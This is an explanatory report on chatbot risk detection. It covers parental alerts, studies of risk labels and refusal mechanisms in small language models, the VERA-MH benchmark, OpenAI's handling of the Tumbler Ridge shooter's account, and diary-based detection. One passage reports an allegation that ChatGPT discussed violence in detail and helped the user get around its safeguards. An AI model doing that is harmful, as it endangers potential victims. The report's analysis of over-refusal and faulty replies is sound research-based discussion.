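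That calculation assumes the alerts were switched on, which OpenAI disputes. According to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), the company says much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. OpenAI says linking can take several hours because it has to check that the adult is the teenager's parent. It says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who led the testing, responds that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts. Tech Times UK reports that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, which may or may not be long enough if activation takes several hours.

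The alerts on older accounts do not settle the dispute. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes them as a sign that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a message is. But the older accounts had presumably also been linked for longer, so OpenAI's explanation would also account for the pattern. Repeating the test on new accounts a few days after linking them would be a simple way to distinguish the two explanations.

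If the institute is right, OpenAI may have chosen this design to reduce false alerts, since repeated signs are better evidence than one. The design would then miss a teenager who plainly states a suicidal intention for the first time, and most parents surely expect an alert in that case. Meta, by contrast, alerts parents about conversations with its own chatbot even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

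The test also found that ChatGPT failed to refer the supposed teenager to crisis support in more than one in four cases that warranted it. OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data show more helpline messages going to users under 18 during the period, but that increase does not necessarily mean ChatGPT missed fewer cases.

### A label can make the answer worse

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots reply more carefully when told that software has detected suicide risk. The study gave eight language models 1,504 posts from Reddit's r/SuicideWatch and two other sets of posts about self-harm. Each model replied to every post under four conditions: with no extra information, with a label describing the post, with instructions written by clinicians, and with both the label and the instructions.

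Another language model, GPT-5-nano, checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the distress, stigmatising the person or giving false information. The label made models less likely to refuse to engage. But on the Reddit posts, it significantly increased the share of faulty replies for four of the eight models and did not significantly reduce it for any.

| Model | Replies with a fault, no label | Replies with a fault, label only |
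|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 57% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52% | 64% |

The label also changed the kinds of faults in the replies. When Gemma-3-27B replied to a set of posts from X (formerly Twitter), the label cut the share of replies that ignored the distress from 12% to 6%, but the share with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. These inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable sources of support and inappropriate advice to escalate. The label seems to have prompted the model to act on the distress without indicating how.

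The clinicians' instructions described how models should acknowledge distress, check immediate safety and guide the person to support. They significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons, even without a label. With both the instructions and a label, only 1.9 to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. The improvement is large, although some of it may come from instructions that closely match the marking scheme, and nobody asked suicidal people whether the replies helped. Li and colleagues similarly found that a warning without detailed instructions made suitable replies rarer for most models.

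Goel and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B that makes the models refuse harmful requests and contributes to refusals when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. Removing it almost eliminated explicit refusals. But on a sample of Reddit posts chosen to include many that had drawn refusals, the share of faulty replies rose from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% for Llama-3.1-8B.

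Most of these models are small or old, and the study used single posts, so the percentages probably don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude today. Even so, any chatbot that receives a flag needs instructions on how to respond, just as a school counsellor does.

### What VERA-MH can test

VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, gives outsiders a way to compare how chatbots handle these conversations. One language model plays a user, and another grades the chatbot on whether it notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, is supportive and respects the limits of AI.

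In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether clinicians agree with the automated grader. They generated 90 conversations from ten user profiles, which differed in suicide risk and in how openly the user talked about it. Three clinicians rated each conversation. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The 0.77 represents much better agreement than OpenAI's 71 to 77% because it already excludes agreement by chance.

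High agreement shows that the grader can replace a clinician in applying this marking scheme, but not that a chatbot with a good grade would recognise real people at risk. The simulated users have a risk level in their profile but no true state to detect, and clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the users were and how well they conveyed that level.

VERA-MH is particularly weak at measuring false flags. It grades a missed sign of risk as having "high potential for harm" and a false positive as having low potential. That is reasonable when a false positive leads only to an unnecessary question, but not when it leads the chatbot to alert a parent. Ninety conversations are also far too few to measure specificity. If two of the ten profiles had no risk, they would account for 18 conversations, and a chatbot that made no false flags in those 18 could still have a specificity of only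 85%. Showing with reasonable confidence that its specificity exceeds 99.9% would take about 3,000 such conversations without a false flag. Bentley and colleagues themselves warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification.

They also note that there are no universal standards for deciding whether a chatbot is safe. Some laws now at least require companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as those able to meet a user's social needs. Their operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm and publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Like Facebook's count of wellness checks, that number won't show whether detection has improved.

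## Tumbler Ridge: violent writing that was flagged but not reported

OpenAI has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, but it does refer some users who seem likely to hurt other people. In June 2025 it decided not to refer a ChatGPT user who had written about gun violence. On 10 February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. OpenAI's software had flagged the account and its staff had reviewed it, so the dispute is about whether they should have told someone.

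### From the flag to the attack

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the outline of what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not refer the case, because they found no "credible and imminent planning". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

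The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered this user's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

The 18-year-old attacker killed two relatives at home, then five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. After learning of the shooting, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) information about the attacker's use of ChatGPT.

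The Wall Street Journal reported the details of the staff's disagreement. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, and some were in favour, but management decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, though O'Leary's letter does not mention a disagreement.

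In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published an article about what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The magazine alleges that the chatbot discussed violence in detail and helped the user get around its safeguards. It did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). Even if the article is accurate, it can show that staff misjudged the case only if they had seen those conversations in June 2025, and they may not have, because the attacker had two accounts.

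### Why the warning looks clearer now

Many attackers reveal their intentions beforehand. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States, 1966 to 2019*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) found that 79 of the 170 shooters they studied (46.5%) had communicated an intention to do harm. For the *Safe School Initiative* (2002), the US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks and found that in 81% of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning an attack.

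Both studies start with attackers and look back at what they said, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI starts with what somebody wrote and has to estimate the chance of an attack. Meehl and Rosen noticed psychologists confusing these two problems, and the mistake is especially tempting after a killing, when attention is on the one account that belonged to the killer.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than the others did, and knowing it changed which facts they considered relevant. A violent scenario that might have seemed like one of many in June 2025 now looks like a rehearsal for the attack.

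Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming that summer. Failing to refer them was probably a serious mistake if there were five, but that is much harder to say if there were 5,000, because the same rule would have sent the police thousands of names. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's later description of its review process includes that number.

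But hindsight accounts for only part of the criticism. If the Wall Street Journal's report is right, some employees wanted to call the police before anyone knew what would happen. Their concern suggests that the case stood out from the violent writing reviewers usually see.

### Ten attackers among 100 million users

Violent thoughts are very common. In *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993), Kenrick and Sheets asked American university students whether they had ever fantasised about killing someone, and roughly three in four men and six in ten women said they had. Students are not a representative sample, and few people type such fantasies into a chatbot, but even a small fraction would produce a lot of violent text. Novelists, gamers, historians and people angry at a former partner also write about violence.

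Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 of whom will carry out a mass attack in the coming year. Half of the 10 write something alarming, and so does one in 10,000 of the other users. A program that flags everyone who writes something alarming and no one else will produce 5 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Its PPV is 0.05%, meaning that about one in 2,000 flagged users will carry out an attack.

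In this example, future attackers are 5,000 times as likely as other users to write something alarming. That is a far stronger signal than in suicide research, where the pooled likelihood ratios for suicide and self-harm were below 10. The PPV is still tiny because, before the flag, the odds that a user is a future attacker are only one in 10 million.

Ten attackers is probably an overestimate. The 170 in the study by Peterson and colleagues were spread across the entire United States over 54 years, or about three a year. But companies also look for much more common kinds of violence, such as threats against a partner or a child. If 2,000 of the 100 million users were going to seriously injure or kill somebody, and half of them wrote something alarming, there would be 1,000 true flags and still about 10,000 false ones, for a PPV of 9%. A program for detecting threats against particular people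 could therefore be useful even if nobody could make it work for mass shootings.

### How threat assessors narrow the field

Threat assessment means judging whether somebody who has caused alarm is likely to attack, and what would make that less likely. Police, schools and some employers have teams for it. They distinguish between making a threat and posing one, because most people who make threats never attack anyone, and attackers often make no direct threat beforehand. In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Fein and Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked a prominent American or come close, and fewer than a tenth had communicated a direct threat to the target or to the police.

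Assessors therefore look for signs of preparation. They want to know whether the person has chosen a target, has the means, has a time in mind, can get weapons and is already known to the police. Someone reading a chatbot conversation can see only part of this.

| What assessors want to know | What a reader of the chat can see | Who may know more |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A person or place, if the user mentions one | Relatives, teachers, the person threatened |
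| Means and access to weapons | Only what the user claims | Police, people in the household |
| Timing | A date or deadline, if the user gives one | Relatives and friends |
| Earlier contact with police | Usually nothing | Police |
| Recent change in behaviour | Changes between chats on one account | Relatives, teachers, colleagues |

The police had already had contact with the Tumbler Ridge attacker over mental health, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI knew about the attacker's chats. Combining what each knew would have given an assessor considerably more information, but nobody can be sure it would have prevented the attack.

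Missing details are also only weak evidence that a user is not planning an attack. Suppose that 40% of users who are planning an attack name a target, compared with 1% of other users who write violently. Naming a target then has a likelihood ratio of 40, which is strong evidence of planning. Not naming one has a likelihood ratio of 60% divided by 99%, or about 0.6, so it lowers the probability only slightly. A rule that requires a named target would cut false flags by 99%, but it would miss 60% of the users who are planning an attack.

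The next table continues the example of the 10 attackers. It assumes that trained reviewers keep four of the five true flags and one in 100 of the false ones. The police then check their records and speak to people who know each user, which leaves three of the four attackers and one in 20 of the other users.

| Stage | Future attackers | Other users | Share who are future attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
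| Software flags the text | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Reviewers read the conversation | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| Police check other information | 3 | 5 | 38% |

Even though the reviewers in this example are extremely good, they send the police 25 harmless people for every attacker. The police investigation that follows can establish most of what reviewers cannot tell from text. But the police can investigate only if the company is willing to refer people who are very probably harmless, and in this example they investigate 100 such people.

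Talking to the person can resolve many cases. In *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell, Sheras and colleagues, 2004), trained school teams evaluated 188 threats by pupils. They resolved about 70% as "transient", meaning the pupil had spoken in anger or as a joke and did not intend to hurt anyone. Follow-up interviews found no sign that any of the 188 threats had been carried out. Some pupils might have acted if nobody had intervened, so the study can't show how many threats were real.

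### Testing language models on violent writing

Better models could improve the first two stages of the table. OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries included invented conversations about harm to others, but they measured how safely ChatGPT replied, not whether it could tell a future attacker from an angry teenager. A referral depends on that distinction.

A test of that ability would be hard to build. Peterson and colleagues found only 79 attackers over 54 years who had revealed their intentions, and some of those did so in speech. If a model identified 60 of the 79, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 85%. Famous attackers' writings are also widely quoted online, so a language model may have seen them in training and could score well because it had memorised who wrote them.

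The harmless examples matter even more. To show with reasonable confidence that a model wrongly flags fewer than one user in 10,000, researchers would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless users and get no false flags. The sample should include people who write crime fiction, revenge fantasies and jokes about their boss, in realistic proportions. As with the Reddit studies, a model's ability to tell manifestos from recipes doesn't show that it can tell dangerous users from harmless ones who write about violence.

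### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria before the public learned about the banned account. O'Leary writes that it did so "several months ago", after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the date.

The main change is that a user no longer has to discuss a target, means and timing for staff to find an imminent and credible risk. This lets staff refer someone whose chats are alarming but vague, but it will also produce more false referrals, since most harmless violent writing is vague too.

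OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process as it stood in April 2026:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan content and behaviour for possible violations.
2. Trained staff read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it.
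3. For a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, staff carry out a deeper investigation and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. If staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the account from June 2025 if it found it today. That may well be true, but the people who reached this conclusion knew that the user had killed eight people. A better test would mix the old conversations with those from 100 other accounts banned for violence and give them to reviewers who did not know the outcome. The new criteria would look very good if the reviewers referred the attacker and three others, but if they referred 80 others, they would have caught the attacker mainly by referring most of the accounts.

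*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon similarly asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the RCMP. The number of new referrals would show how much looser the criteria had become. The review would also cover people whom staff had already reviewed and banned, who would be missed if the looser criteria applied only to new cases.

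### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, a rate of more than 800 a year. It appears to have made far fewer before. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of another Wall Street Journal report, gives the usual number as 15 to 30 a year. The two figures may not count the same things, but looser criteria probably explain much of the increase. More users, better detection or more violent conversations may also have contributed.

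Referrals are still rare. If ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, as Michigan Public assumed earlier in 2026, OpenAI referred about one user in 4.5 million during the quarter.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement does not state which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users and conversations they came from. It also gives no figures for earlier quarters. Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can estimate the PPV. Even arrests would be an imperfect measure, because police can arrest someone who would never have attacked, and a police visit may prevent an attack without leading to an arrest.

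OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other involved a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

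If the allegation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. But the case is weak evidence about the 200, because OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began. Counting back from his release puts the start of his detention around 20 June. The lawyer's objection also matters for any referral from a chatbot, since an assessor would want to know whether the user raised the subject of violence or the chatbot encouraged it.

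OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including referrals by country or any other particular measure. The reports would be most useful if they included the number of cases at each stage of review and what police concluded about each referral.

OpenAI is also adding responses that do not involve the police. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. A parent can talk to the teenager and may know whether there are weapons in the house, but the alert would not help with an 18-year-old.

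### Canada's response

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the attack and came away disappointed. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not act quickly, according to The Logic. Two days later, O'Leary's letter promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called these commitments "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum threshold for reporting. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

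In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. The bill had not become law by late September, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). Much depends on whether and when those protocols must include calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety organisation, similarly said in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how its details are worked out.

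Courts may be the first to decide whether OpenAI should have reported the chats. Victims and their families have sued the company in California for negligence because it did not. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. The province also sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

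### A therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced the same choice between privacy and safety for decades. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or telling the police.

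The psychologist in this case reported the threat to the police, but the referral failed because the officers relied on a brief impression of the patient. People often cite the case as an argument for reporting threats to the police, but the court imposed a duty to protect the person at risk, and calling the police may not be enough to fulfil it.

Canada's Supreme Court considered a related question in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which a psychiatrist had assessed an accused man for his defence lawyer and believed he was dangerous. The court allowed disclosure when there is a clear risk of serious injury or death to an identifiable person or group and the danger is imminent. This is close to OpenAI's threshold, but the court said a danger is imminent if it creates a sense of urgency, even if the harm might be some time away. If OpenAI's staff took "imminent" to mean within days or weeks, they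 were using a stricter test than the court's. By that test, they may have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent, since the attack was more than seven months away.

A therapist has much better evidence than a company that reads chats, having met the patient and being able to ask about a target or a weapon and keep seeing the patient afterwards. A company with hundreds of millions of users also constantly has to decide whether to report someone, which a therapist with 50 patients rarely has to do.

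Even for therapists, a duty to report may do harm. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This could be because patients stop mentioning violent thoughts, or because therapists avoid patients who have them. States differ in many other ways that affect homicide, so the estimate is far from conclusive, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always makes people safer.

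### Should companies report more?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that OpenAI can refer a user to the police without concluding that the user will attack. OpenAI can't check whether a user has guns or a history with the police, so it should pass on cases it can't resolve to someone who can. Under a "credible and imminent" threshold, the company has to finish its assessment without that information. A ban is also a poor substitute for a referral. The Tumbler Ridge attacker could tell from the ban that OpenAI had noticed, but nobody who could have intervened in person found out. Eby adds that companies should not set their own thresholds when they face no consequences for failing to meet them.

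The best argument against a lower reporting threshold starts with the thousands of people it would wrongly expose to the police. In August 2025, six months before the attack, many ChatGPT users were angry to learn that OpenAI reported any threats at all, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. If people with violent thoughts expect a visit from the police, some will stop writing about them or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. They would then miss a chance to be talked down, and the software would have less of the writing it needs to detect risk. A legal duty to report could make this worse, since staff who fear liability will report doubtful cases to protect themselves, as school staff may under Tennessee's threat law.

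Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, also worries that such a duty could spread from chatbots to the emails, text messages and documents that technology companies handle, and so cover almost everything people write. He accepts that a referral would have been better in this case, but thinks the company should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He would start by making companies publish their standards and the number of people they report.

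Publishing those numbers makes sense whichever side is right, because the disagreement depends partly on facts that only the companies have. The case for a lower referral threshold would be strong if 50 of OpenAI's 200 referrals had led police to someone with a weapon and a plan, but weak if only one had.

There are also options between calling the police and doing nothing. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, Solomon and OpenAI reportedly discussed protocols for having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. Such a panel could act on weaker evidence than the police should, particularly if it could check records without sending officers to anyone's door. It would also read the private conversations of many people who were never going to hurt anyone, so it would need strict limits on what it could keep and whom it could tell.

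## Private diaries: research on journals, and an arrest in Florida

In September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a woman over threats she had allegedly typed to Claude. She later said she used AI like a diary, and she may have thought nobody would ever read what she wrote. The company apparently reported the writing, unlike in Tumbler Ridge, where the dispute was about a company that read violent writing and did not report it.

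A diarist who expects no reader has less reason to hide despair, because nobody will worry or phone a doctor, but also has no reason to be fair or accurate. Someone can write "I could kill him" about a brother who borrowed the car and have no intention of hurting him. Diaries also contain song lyrics, scenes from stories and furious letters that the writer never sends. Compared with public posts, they are therefore probably more informative about how people feel but less useful for predicting what they will do.

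A long diary also shows how its author writes on an ordinary bad day, which a single post can't.

### Diaries with a psychiatrist as reader

Researchers can study diaries only if somebody lets them read the entries, so most research diaries have an audience. *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used 428 entries by 91 people who had signed up for a Korean diary app called Mind Station. Participants described the day's events, their reflections and their feelings, and a psychiatrist edited and sent a reply. Each participant also received about $22.

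The researchers labelled an entry depressive if, close to the day of writing, its author scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire or at least 8 on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. About 28 of the 85 people who answered at the start met one of these cut-offs. The researchers labelled 73 entries (17%) depressive. The next table gives average results for three of the language models, with the PPV recalculated for a population in which 5% of entries are depressive.

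| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV in the study | PPV at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trained on diaries and told to reason in steps | 64% | 96% | 76% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5, no extra training | 93% | 76% | 45% | 17% |
| GPT-4, no extra training | 100% | 65% | 38% | 13% |

The trained model was 90% accurate, but a program that labeled every entry non-depressive would have been 83% accurate. GPT-4 missed no depressive entries because it flagged nearly half the entries. Both models are now old, and a current one might well do better.

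The labels are a bigger problem. When an entry had no questionnaire score, a psychiatrist read it and labelled it, and "I am very stressed" could be enough to label it depressive. A psychiatrist could also relabel a depressed person's later entry as non-depressive if it contained something like "Today was a good day". For these entries, the models were tested on whether they matched a psychiatrist's reading of the same text, which is easier than detecting whether the writer was depressed. The researchers also appear to have divided the data by entry, so the trained model may have been tested on people whose other entries were in its training data.

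Diarists usually write a lot about themselves. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, a study of patients' written narratives, language models detected depression best from what patients wrote about themselves. Without examples to learn from, the models had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.73 on these passages, while a smaller model trained for the task reached 0.84.

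### Suicidal thoughts in invented journals

Some mental health apps invite patients to keep a journal, but clinicians can't read every entry. In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could sort entries for one such platform, NeuroFlow, where several of the researchers work. To protect patients' privacy, they had GPT-4o Mini write the entries instead of using real ones, and kept 125 that clinicians found "passably human".

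Five clinicians rated each entry as showing no, low, moderate or high risk, and their consensus served as the correct rating. They considered 50 of the 125 entries serious enough to need intervention. A combination of five GPT models found 47 of them and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 75, for a PPV of 87%. If 1% of entries needed intervention, the PPV would be about 9%.

The clinicians gave an entry exactly the same rating only 56% of the time. On the 42 entries they felt least confident about, their agreement was barely better than chance. The models matched the clinicians' consensus on 83% of these, but that consensus is a poor measure of accuracy because the clinicians hardly agreed. Software would also be most useful on these entries, since the obvious ones are easy to judge without much help. One of the five models was judging text that it had written itself, which may have made the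 task easier.

### What teenagers type on their phones

In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) used an app that records typing to collect over six million entries from 465 American teenagers in two groups at elevated risk of suicide. They asked the teenagers about past suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and measured current suicidal thoughts with a questionnaire. Most of the entries their software flagged came from messaging and social media, but about 12% came from places such as search boxes and notes apps, where the teenager was probably not writing to anyone.

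Staff read 171,468 entries by 22 of the teenagers and found that 749 (0.44%) concerned suicide. A list of phrases adapted to teenage slang found 86% of these, with a PPV of 57%. The list's specificity works out at about 99.7%, but more than two in five of its flags were wrong because so few entries concerned suicide. GPT-4o mini found just as many of the 749 entries, but its PPV was 36%, so it raised more than twice as many false flags. Among younger children at lower risk, only 0.06% of entries concerned suicide, and the list's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40.

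These figures concern only what the text is about. In one of the two groups, staff read all 8,247 flagged entries to see what the writers meant. About 53% concerned suicide, but a fifth of those were jokes or exaggeration, and others were about friends, celebrities or the past. Only an estimated 14.5% of the entries about suicide, or roughly 8% of all flagged entries, expressed the writer's own current suicidal thoughts or behaviour and seemed sincere.

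A single flag is also weak evidence about the writer's history. The odds that an entry would be flagged were only about a third higher for teenagers who had ever had suicidal thoughts or behaviour than for those who had not. Because flags were so rare, this means a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The link was stronger when staff counted only entries about the writer's own thoughts.

### One entry or a change from the usual

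The share of sincere entries varied widely between teenagers. If somebody jokes about dying every time they get homework, another joke means very little, but the same words from someone who never talks like that could be alarming.

Suppose two diarists, one gloomy and one cheerful, each have a 1% chance of being suicidal this week. Both write a bleak entry in 60% of suicidal weeks. In ordinary weeks, the gloomy diarist writes one 30% of the time and the cheerful diarist 2% of the time.

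| Diarist | Likelihood ratio of a bleak entry | Chance of being suicidal after one |
|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 60% / 30% = 2 | 2% |
| Cheerful | 60% / 2% = 30 | 23% |

Software that ignores who wrote the entry would treat both as equally worrying, and would flag the gloomy diarist 15 times as often in ordinary weeks. Software that knows each writer's norm could instead calculate

departure from the norm = (this week's score − the writer's average score) / the writer's usual spread

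where the spread is the standard deviation of the writer's weekly scores.

Estimating a personal baseline takes a lot of writing. With five entries, the estimated spread would typically be off by about a third, and with 50 by about a tenth. Neither study could test whether a personal baseline helps, because Shin and colleagues had an average of 4.7 entries per person and judged each entry separately, while Holley and colleagues used invented journals with no continuing author to compare with.

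A baseline doesn't remove the base-rate problem either. People's writing changes when they fall in love, start a job or lose a parent. If weekly scores follow a bell curve and vary independently, an alert set at two standard deviations above the average would go off about 1.2 times a year for a writer with nothing wrong. At three standard deviations, about 7% of such writers would have a false alert each year, but the software would miss more real changes.

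It can also miss people who have been suicidal for as long as they have kept the diary, because their despair is part of the baseline. The gloomy diarist's risk might be much higher than 1% every week. A system would have to consider both how despairing the writing is and how much it has changed.

The change may not be towards darker language. The entry about the headphones is calm, and a program that looked only for growing misery would miss it. If the previous month's entries were desperate, the calm might be the most worrying thing about this one. But if the writer has recorded small chores every evening for three years, the entry is normal apart from its last line.

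Testing this properly requires asking the same people about suicidal thoughts repeatedly. Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, did so for 28 days with 79 adults, all of whom had had suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past month. Software also captured the participants' phone screens every five seconds during use. Because everyone was at risk, it is more useful to predict when each person's thoughts will get worse. A single score for the whole group could hide how well a model does this, since it can do well just by recognising which participants are usually worse off. The method is also far more intrusive than reading a diary.

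### Does keeping a diary help?

People who stop writing because someone might report them could lose something that was doing them good. *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) pooled 146 randomised studies in which people wrote or talked about upsetting experiences. On average they did better afterwards, but the effect was small, with a correlation of 0.075. This means the average participant would do better than about 56% of people who had not taken part. *Effects of Expressive Writing on Depressive Symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) found no significant lasting benefit for depression across 39 randomised trials.

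Diary app users' average scores for depression and suicidal thoughts fell over two weeks, but neither change was statistically significant. At most 34 of the 85 people who answered at the start answered again. The study had no comparison group, and any improvement could have come from the psychiatrists' replies.

For most people, then, giving up a diary is probably a small loss. It could be much larger for someone who has nobody else to confide in, or who brings the diary to a therapist. Researchers who run expressive writing experiments usually promise participants confidentiality, so the results may not apply to a diary that a company can send to the police.

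### Two messages to Claude

According to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026), the woman wrote at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right now. About 20 hours later, at 1:07 a.m. the next day, she wrote that this was the "last chance", that she was done and that she had got a new gun.

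According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, and human reviewers then judged them serious enough to report to the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed this account. Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. Constantin's *'You are never truly anonymous'* (2026) cites court records that list a felony charge for a written threat, filed on 30 September, and an arraignment set for 2 November. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison. She had not been convicted when these reports appeared in October.

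Assuming the arrest report quotes the messages accurately, the flag was clearly correct about what was written. The messages contain an explicit threat, so the case provides little evidence of how well Anthropic detects implicit risk.

Her state of mind is much less certain. She may have been planning an attack, venting, drunk or in despair. "Last chance" and "I'm done" could even be signs of suicidal thoughts. Anthropic has a separate protocol for those, which aims to connect users with crisis support. Her earlier conversations might help clarify what she meant. If she had threatened the sheriff every week for a year, these messages would be weaker evidence than if she had never written anything like them.

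On the 26th she wrote that she would attack "now", but 20 hours later she was typing to Claude again, which suggests that the first message was at least partly exaggeration. The mention of a new gun, however, suggests that she was serious. The arrest made it impossible to find out what she would have done, just as a friend's visit would have for the diarist with the headphones.

The lack of an audience also matters legally. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* explains that the Florida law covers a threat only if the sender transmits it in a way that lets another person view it. A private notebook would presumably not qualify, but a conversation with Claude might, because Anthropic's staff can review flagged messages. The woman may not have known that, so her lawyers could argue that writing to Claude was no more a threat than writing in a notebook.

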